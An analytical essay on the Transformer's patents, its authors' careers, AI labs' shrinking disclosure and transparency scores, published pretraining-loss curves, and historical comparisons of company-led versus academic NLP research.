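Google filed a provisional patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, 20 days before the paper appeared, with the paper's eight authors as inventors. The first patent followed in 2019 and the second, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), in July 2020. The patent text covers possible uses well beyond the paper's experiments, including speech recognition, summarizing, answering questions, making images from text, and predicting treatments from medical records.

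Google's 2020 patent may cover GPT, which has only a decoder, although many people believe it covers only networks with both an encoder and a decoder. Its broadest claim describes a system that turns an input sequence into an output sequence with a decoder, which computes a query for each position and compares it with keys from the earlier positions. That claim doesn't mention an encoder, and attention to an encoder's output appears only in a narrower claim. A court might still read the broad claim narrowly, because the rest of the patent describes a network with both an encoder and a decoder.

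Google also applied for a patent on the decoder alone, in Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*. The same seven people had published a paper in January 2018, five months before GPT, in which a decoder-only Transformer wrote Wikipedia-style articles. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024* lists a patent with that title, granted on 30 January 2024.

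Google is not known to have sued anyone over its Transformer patent. It may have licensed the patent privately, and the patent can also discourage competitors from suing Google, because Google could sue them in return. In November 2026, a Texas technology company sued Anthropic over a set of patents on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*.

### Where the eight authors went

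All eight authors eventually left Google, most of them for start-ups.

| Author | Left | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, an AI start-up that became a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA molecules with neural networks |
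| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, and later joined Anthropic |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI |

Google was probably the first company to profit from the Transformer, though indirectly, by using BERT in its search engine from October 2019. OpenAI was the first to make a business of selling a general language model, with GPT-3 in 2020, and its ChatGPT then became far better known than any of Google's models.

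Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, recounts how Shazeer pressed Google to release a chatbot called Meena, could not get approval, and left in 2021. Google brought him back three years later through a $2.7 billion licensing deal and made him a co-leader of Gemini. In June 2026 he left again to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Huxiu also blames Google's slow reviews for this second departure, but that is a journalist's interpretation. In his announcement, which Moyo (2026) quotes in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer gave no reason and called the decision difficult.

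### How disclosure narrowed

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the large one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent computer science graduates had already released their own full-size replica in August.

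In June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release its weights. The paper still described the model's size, design, mixture of training texts and compute, so a laboratory with enough money could attempt a copy. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

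Google also became more guarded about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval to publish harder to get. One researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. A former researcher said that not being able to publish kills a research career, a harm that Stern's study would predict. These accounts come from unnamed current and former staff, and Google DeepMind went on publishing many other papers.

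The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclose a model's size, the source of its data, or how people use it. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani said that companies were becoming less transparent. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and two others scored zero on basic information about their models.

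The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because the team made several items stricter in 2025 and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average is about 50, so they account for roughly half the fall. Mistral also did not submit a report in 2025, so the team had to gather its information from public sources. But companies also became less willing to take part. In 2025, 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier.

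### The laboratories that still publish

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives almost every kind of detail that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. It covers the design, the 671 billion weights, the 14.8 trillion training tokens and the 2.8 million GPU hours, but not the training texts themselves. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also published methods along with weights, including the tests that led both companies to use linear attention.

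Reasoning models are an example of how outside researchers were affected when companies published less. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems at length, but did not explain how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and training method. Within days a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a model with 3 billion weights and less than 30 dollars of computing. University researchers could study the idea because a competitor of OpenAI had described one way to do it.

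DeepSeek's reasons resemble Rosenberg's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that openness helps to attract talent. A company that is trying to catch up also gives away less by publishing than the leader does, and releasing its model weights for free attracts users who would not otherwise consider its models. If Chinese companies are open mainly because they are behind, they may become less open after taking the lead.

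Openness about methods is also different from what the transparency index measures. The index gives credit for disclosing data sources, usage and accountability, which matter to customers and regulators. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. For a researcher who wants to build a better model, though, DeepSeek's papers are probably more useful than the disclosures that earn a high score.

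### What one release made possible

Anyone who can download a model can measure its loss, the measure of prediction used in the scaling studies. Closed services rarely return the probabilities needed to calculate loss, so outsiders had to use small models to estimate how fast companies' pre-training was improving.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of the model recipes and text collections that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about three times as many as it took to train the base Transformer, but leading companies use millions of times more. The study also leaves out whatever companies have kept secret.

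On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code, measured before any instruction training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used 13 of these models to estimate how much progress had sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The loss is an average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the right next token, so the typical probability was growing by about 2 per cent a year (a factor of $e^{0.022}$) and is now growing by about 17 per cent a year ($e^{0.156}$).

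METR needed OpenAI's data to make this estimate. It had previously reported faster progress, apparently at Anthropic, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took that as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research. But METR could share almost none of the data behind that earlier assessment, as dprkay (2026) complained in *dprkay's Shortform*. Because OpenAI's figures were public, outsiders could dispute the interpretation, and they immediately did.

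One objection is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model released around March 2026. This would produce a steep line for a while without any lasting change of pace. That explanation fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

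The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the result. Outsiders can't check, because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

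We also can't use the record to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the release as "great and rare transparency" but wanted to see the same plot against training compute. On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, and Kaplan acknowledged that laboratories rarely share such data. Anthropic's curve is the most useful check on the idea that OpenAI was merely catching up, although the two companies' figures are not directly comparable if they come from different test texts.

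### Are the reasons for secrecy good?

The simpler reason is commercial. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. A company that spends billions on models has little reason to hand the results to competitors. Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy, because a patent has to describe the invention in public and competitors' training runs are hard to inspect to check for infringement. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found that OpenAI patents products but not model architecture or pre-training, as one would expect if it relies on secrecy to protect its methods.

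Secrecy gives companies limited protection against competitors, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies. Shazeer, who moved from the leadership of Gemini to OpenAI, can't take Google's code or weights, but he knows which experiments failed. Few people move from a leading company to a university, so secrecy probably keeps more from academics than from the competitors it is meant to stop.

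The safety argument for publishing less is that detailed publications help people misuse models and speed up a race that leaves companies too little time for precautions. Sceptics point to GPT-2, where the feared harm did not appear and outsiders copied the model within six months, but this is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. A stronger objection is that companies also withhold details such as a model's size and types of input. Weights and training methods could plausibly help a malicious user, but it is hard to see how these details would. Companies also benefit from secrecy whatever its effect on safety. According to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind had held back research that made Gemini look bad. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that companies lack incentives to be highly transparent and that governments may have to require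 more transparency.

In November 2026 Pachocki argued for disclosure on safety grounds. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and accepted that publishing OpenAI's record gives competitors "a clearer picture" of its position. The limits might not slow progress much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, scores on a general index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, but was unsure whether this holds for closed models. Pachocki's argument also doesn't cover training methods, which university researchers need to know to build on the work, because companies can agree on limits by publishing only their models' loss.

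## What does the case show about scientific change led by companies?

Companies had already upset academic research on language twice before the Transformer. Around 1990 IBM researchers built a system that learned to translate from statistics, and in 2005 Google revealed language models far larger than any university could train. In image recognition, the upset came from the University of Toronto, which produced AlexNet in 2012. The network made deep learning the standard method, and companies took it up within months.

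| | IBM's statistical translation, 1990 | Google's n-gram models, 2005 | AlexNet, 2012 | Transformer, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who originated it | Speech researchers at IBM | Google, partly with methods from universities | University of Toronto | Google, mostly from published parts |
| Cost to reproduce | Six weeks' work for a team of ten in 1999 | Over 1,000 processor cores and a trillion words | Two gaming GPUs for under a week | Eight GPUs for 12 hours |
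| Code released? | Not in usable form | No, only a table of word counts | Yes | Yes |
| Time until academics used or matched it | About ten years | Eight years | About two years | Two to four years, mostly through BERT |
| What academics did next | Rebuilt the tools and improved the method | Wrote efficient software, collected data, tried grammar and neural networks | Built deeper networks, and many joined companies | Fine-tuned and analysed BERT |

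Low computing costs and available code seem to have mattered more to adoption than who made the discovery. AlexNet and the Transformer both came with code, needed only a few GPUs, and spread within a few years. But the field was also much bigger by then, and researchers already shared software online, which would have helped any new method spread faster.

### IBM's translators

IBM's method came from outside translation research. Frederick Jelinek ran the company's speech recognition group. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he called the physicist Robert Mercer "a gift from heaven". IBM had hired Mercer for another group, then abolished that group before he arrived.

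Warren Weaver had suggested translating by statistics in 1949, and researchers soon gave the idea up. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, blamed weak computers and a shortage of text for that, and thought both problems had gone. To translate a French sentence $f$, their system looks for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

$$P(e)\times P(f\mid e)$$

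The first factor is a language model, which gives high scores to fluent English. The second is a translation model, which gives high scores to English that could have produced the French. Neither model has to be very good. If the French means "Jon appeared on TV", a crude language model may give a high score to "TV appeared on Jon", and a crude translation model may give one to "Jon appeared in TV", but only the correct translation scores well on both.

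The training text came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. In a first experiment, the group used 40,000 pairs of sentences to estimate 81 million probabilities, nearly all of them for pairs of words drawn from the 9,000 most common in each language. In the results, "the" usually became "le" or "la". The most likely translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

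Many translation researchers disliked IBM's statistical approach. Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, describes a 1992 conference at which the two camps staged a "medieval disputation". Wilks (1993) inferred that even IBM's researchers no longer believed pure statistics would give usable translations, but said they had done the field a great service by reminding it to collect data on a large scale.

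IBM did not seem sure what to do with its lead. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) found no clear sign that the company would soon build a product, and noted that the group had no imposed schedule. When a researcher from Carnegie Mellon University asked how the group would fix its 15 per cent error rate, Mercer replied, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not." Mercer and Peter Brown soon left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, which they were running by the time they looked back on the work in *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013).

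Statistical methods spread through the rest of NLP during the 1990s, but in translation they were still a minority approach in 1999. That summer, Al-Onaizan, Curin and colleagues (*Statistical Machine Translation*, 1999) spent six weeks at Johns Hopkins University rebuilding IBM's models as a toolkit that anyone could use. They thought the mathematics had discouraged translation researchers, but that the lack of shared software and data was the biggest obstacle.

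The team could not recover everything. IBM had described its decoder, the program that searches for the best translation, only in outline in a patent. Team member John Lafferty had co-written the 1990 paper, and the team also spoke to Brown and two other former members of the IBM group, who had forgotten many of the details. The rebuilt decoder took seconds to translate a short sentence, which could take IBM's hours, mostly because computers had improved. Late in the workshop, the team built a Chinese-to-English translator in a day.

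Franz Josef Och, another member of the team, then extended its training program into GIZA++ at RWTH Aachen. The Moses toolkit, which most university groups came to use, relied on GIZA++. Och joined Google in 2004.

### Google's trillion words

In 2005 Och gave an invited talk at an ACL workshop. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, by Naomi Saphra and colleagues, describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who was there. Och showed a chart on which the score kept rising as the training text grew, up to a system that had used more than a trillion words and a thousand processor cores. Professors expected to lose their grants, and doctoral students wondered whether their dissertations still mattered.

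Google had enlarged the language model in IBM's formula. The translation model needs pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce, but the language model needs only English text, which is plentiful on the web. Google's language model was still a table of counts of short word sequences, known as n-grams. In 2006 Google released such a table, made from about a trillion words of web text, but it did not release its translation system.

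Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware beat them in 2013. Saphra and colleagues credit KenLM, Kenneth Heafield's program for handling n-gram models efficiently. Heafield's group built an n-gram model from 126 billion words in under three days on a single machine. Google had reached 2 trillion words by 2007, about 16 times as many, but matching the scores did not require that much text. Each doubling of the text adds roughly the same number of points, and 16 times the text is only four doublings.

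Other researchers worked on problems where text, rather than hardware, was scarce. Google's first system covered only Arabic and English. Researchers collected the proceedings of the European Parliament, paid people online to translate Arabic dialects, and quickly assembled Haitian Creole data after the 2010 earthquake. Many also tried to add grammar to translation systems. According to Saphra and colleagues, Google tested the promising versions at full scale, yet its statistical system remained a table of phrases to the end. The few researchers who tried neural networks did better, though the idea took nearly a decade to catch on.

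### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 round of an image recognition competition. Each system had five guesses at what each photograph showed. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

The network had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Multiplying training time by the cards' speed, as the Transformer team later did, gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a little under half the base Transformer's total. The three also released their GPU code. The more than a million training photographs came from another university project, ImageNet.

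In March 2013 Google bought the small company the three had set up. By 2014 nearly every team in the competition used networks of the same type. Google won the main event that year, with a group from the University of Oxford second, and in 2015 Microsoft won with the residual connections that the Transformer team later borrowed. A university had made the breakthrough, but within three years companies were ahead, because the next gains came from larger networks and more experiments. Companies also moved ahead in NLP, where a company had made the breakthrough. This suggests that whether universities or companies lead depends less on who has the idea than on how expensive it becomes to improve it.

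### Are gaps in scale temporary?

Saphra and colleagues call the years after 2005 the first era of large language models, and argue from them that universities will catch up again. By their account, once Google had used the web's text, each further gain required doubling the data, which meant buying twice the hardware or waiting for prices to fall. Well-funded teams looked for quicker gains elsewhere, while academics caught up by writing better software and waiting for computing power to grow, which it did by doubling about every two years (Moore's law). Similar signs of catching up seemed to be present in 2023: start-ups were selling cheap training, institutions were pooling resources to build public models, and BERT, once out of reach for small laboratories, ran on a laptop.

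Hardware has not followed this pattern so far. Academic set-ups improved faster than Moore's law between 2020 and 2025, but the compute used for notable models grew so much faster that the gap widened nearly 300-fold.

The argument is stronger for a fixed model such as GPT-3. Four A100 GPUs can do about 1/165 of GPT-3's training in 18 days. If academic hardware keeps improving 14-fold every five years, the typical group will be able to do all of it in 18 days by about 2035. That would be 15 years after GPT-3 appeared, compared with a wait of eight years in translation. But matching GPT-3 doesn't require repeating its training exactly. Patel and Han found that better text and model recipes together reduce the computation needed about 44-fold. If those savings also hold for larger models, the same four GPUs could match the quality of GPT-3's predictions after about ten weeks.

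The comparison with 2005 fails mainly because the leading companies' motives have changed. The n-gram model was one component of a translator that Google gave away, so Google had little reason to double its hardware bill for another point of translation quality. Companies now sell the language model itself, and spend billions of dollars a quarter to keep it ahead. Saphra and colleagues were right that efficient methods invented on cheap machines also work on huge ones, as FlashAttention did. But companies adopt those methods too, so the methods don't close the gap between companies and academic labs.

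Academics can also get strong models by downloading them or by pooling public money, as Switzerland did for Apertus. Neither quite restores their position in 2013, when a university group could beat commercial translation systems with its own tools. Neural translation arrived the next year, dominated the competitions by 2016, and replaced Google's n-gram system that same year. Universities had therefore caught up in the older method shortly before it became obsolete, though one of them, the University of Montreal, had helped develop its replacement.

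Saphra and colleagues warned that history does not always repeat, and that nobody could have counted on the recovery of 2013. Only six and a half years have passed since GPT-3, so it is too early to call their argument wrong. But the evidence since 2023 counts against it for frontier models and supports it only for models that companies have surpassed.

### Do company-funded papers get more attention?

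Because these histories are few, they can be read in several ways, and larger counts of papers are a useful check. In their study of funding, Gnewuch and Ruas also compared the citations of company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers. For 2018 to 2022, they traced about 1.8 million citations made by AI papers and 2.3 million received by them.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Mean age of the works cited |
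|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.08 years |

The medians are good evidence that company-funded papers attract more citations. The study's headline figure, that 12 per cent of them have a high impact against 4 and 2 per cent in the other two groups, is less reliable. The study divided each group's h-index by its number of papers to get these percentages. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The h-index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, which favours the smallest group.

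Funding type is also a weak predictor of any single paper's citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives under 2 per cent. The study cannot show whether the money improved the research, because companies may fund groups that already write well-cited papers.

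The study's title also says that company-funded work is more insular, but on the study's measure it was less insular than publicly funded or unfunded work. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of a group's citations that go to its own kind of paper and subtracted the average share that all three groups send there. Company-funded papers scored +2. They would get that score if, for example, 12 per cent of their citations went to other company-funded papers and the other two groups each sent 9 per cent there, making the average 10. Publicly funded and unfunded papers both scored higher.

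Company-funded papers cite slightly newer work than other papers do. On average, the work they cite is about three and a half months newer than the work cited by unfunded papers, and less than two months newer than the work cited by publicly funded papers.

### Who moved towards whom?

If companies were pulling academics towards their own interests, the two sides' papers should become more alike, and in NLP they have. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a program that found the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in 17,783 papers from 2000 to 2022. For each year they counted the names in papers written only by academics and in papers written only by company researchers, and compared the two lists by cosine similarity:

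$$\cos(a,c)=\frac{a\cdot c}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Suppose academics mention BERT three times and a parser four times. If company researchers mention BERT four times and the parser three times, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If they mention BERT five times and never mention the parser, it is 0.6.

The similarity rose gradually for most of the period and much faster from 2018, when BERT appeared. The lists also began to go out of date faster, so papers only three years apart had clearly less in common. Some of the rise could come simply from the lists getting longer, since short lists differ more by chance. But a separate comparison of titles and abstracts showed a broadly similar pattern.

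Citations also shifted towards companies, with a growing share from 2013 going to papers with only company authors. Over half the citations in every type of paper, including those by companies, still went to purely academic work. Company authors favoured citing company papers more strongly than academics favoured citing academic ones. These findings are consistent with the funding study, because many papers that companies fund have university authors.

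Zhao and colleagues also examined 642 papers that name hardware such as GPUs. These cited academic work less than other papers, even when matched with papers of similar date, team size and number of references. This result comes closest to connecting the need for computing power with reliance on companies, though 642 is a small share of the total, and a paper can need a lot of hardware without naming any.

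None of this shows which side moved toward the other. Academics may have followed companies, or both may have adopted BERT because it worked. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot separate cause from effect, and that fashion may account for some of the convergence.

### Does company involvement narrow research?

The best-known evidence of narrowing is an analysis of AI preprints by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that papers with company authors covered a narrower range than academic ones, with more deep learning and less work on health or social effects. Gnewuch and Ruas found a weaker version of the same tendency. In company-funded papers, 77 per cent of citations were to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 per cent in publicly funded papers and 72 per cent in unfunded ones. Publicly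 funded papers leaned more towards theory.

Joint papers seem to differ less. Yamauchi and Katsurai could barely tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of other papers. They found that the share of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI started to rise around 2018, peaked in about 2020 or 2021, and has fallen since. Few companies were involved, and Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each took part in more than 500 of the 1,919 joint papers. So if joint work did influence the field's direction, most of that influence came from a handful of companies.

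Companies can specialise without narrowing the whole field, as long as academics keep working on other things. The evidence that academics have narrowed their work is stronger for methods than for topics. Almost everyone now uses pre-trained Transformers, but researchers apply them to more languages and problems than NLP covered in 2010.

### Leadership or capture?

IBM's work on statistical translation is the best example for people who think companies lead research well. Translation researchers had dropped statistics for 40 years, and most still rejected it a decade after IBM brought it back. IBM's group had no deadline, so it could pursue an unpopular idea, much as the Transformer team could ignore linguistics. Supporters of company-led research can also point to what companies have since given away, from BERT to PyTorch, and to the fact that academics freely cite company papers. But their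 case is weaker because IBM's method became widely usable only after a university workshop rebuilt it, and its training data came from a parliament.

People who speak of capture worry less about bad papers than about who chooses the research questions. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an essay by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that the industry's incentives affect which questions seem worth asking and which answers earn grants and tenure. They compare this with the way drug companies can neglect the illnesses of poor people. They also cite a study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that 59 per cent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company.

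Financial ties do not prove that anyone changed a conclusion. The clearest case of a company interfering with research is Timnit Gebru's. In 2020 Google managers asked her to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected and left the company, which Google described as a resignation and she described as a dismissal. Together with the reports that Google DeepMind held back unflattering results about Gemini, this is good evidence that a company will interfere with its own researchers' work when the work is embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence about university researchers, whom companies cannot order to withdraw a paper.

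Much of the other evidence fits both accounts, because academics would cite companies more, adopt their tools and drop older problems whether companies do the best work or have captured the field. To tell the two apart, one has to look at problems that matter but make no money. When Saphra and colleagues wrote, most of the world's 7,000 or so languages still had no translation systems, as the capture account predicts. But the efforts they list to change this include Meta's No Language Left Behind, alongside Masakhane, a network of African researchers, so in this case at least, a company worked on a problem with little obvious profit.

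### What the successes leave out

The four changes were included because they succeeded, so the comparison can't show whether companies or universities succeed more often. Suppose companies start 100 ambitious projects and three transform a field, while universities start 1,000 and ten do. A historian who sees only the 13 successes will conclude that universities do better, although the companies succeeded three times as often. If the companies had actually started 1,000 projects but disclosed only 100, the historian would be right. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number, because companies seldom publish their failures.

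Nobody can also observe what would have happened if Google had kept the Transformer secret or never built it. The other three cases are a poor substitute, partly because they involve some of the same people. Och helped universities to rebuild IBM's method and then led Google's use of it. Sutskever worked on AlexNet, on Google's recurrent translator and on GPT. Kevin Knight took part in the 1999 workshop, and Vaswani later worked with Knight's group at the University of Southern California. The four cases are closer to one community moving back and forth between universities and companies for 30 years than to four separate tests of how companies change a science.

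Whether a case counts as a success depends on when it is judged. Someone listing the successes in 1998 would have had good reason to leave out IBM, because it had no translation product, its leading researchers had gone to a hedge fund, and hardly any translation researchers used its method.
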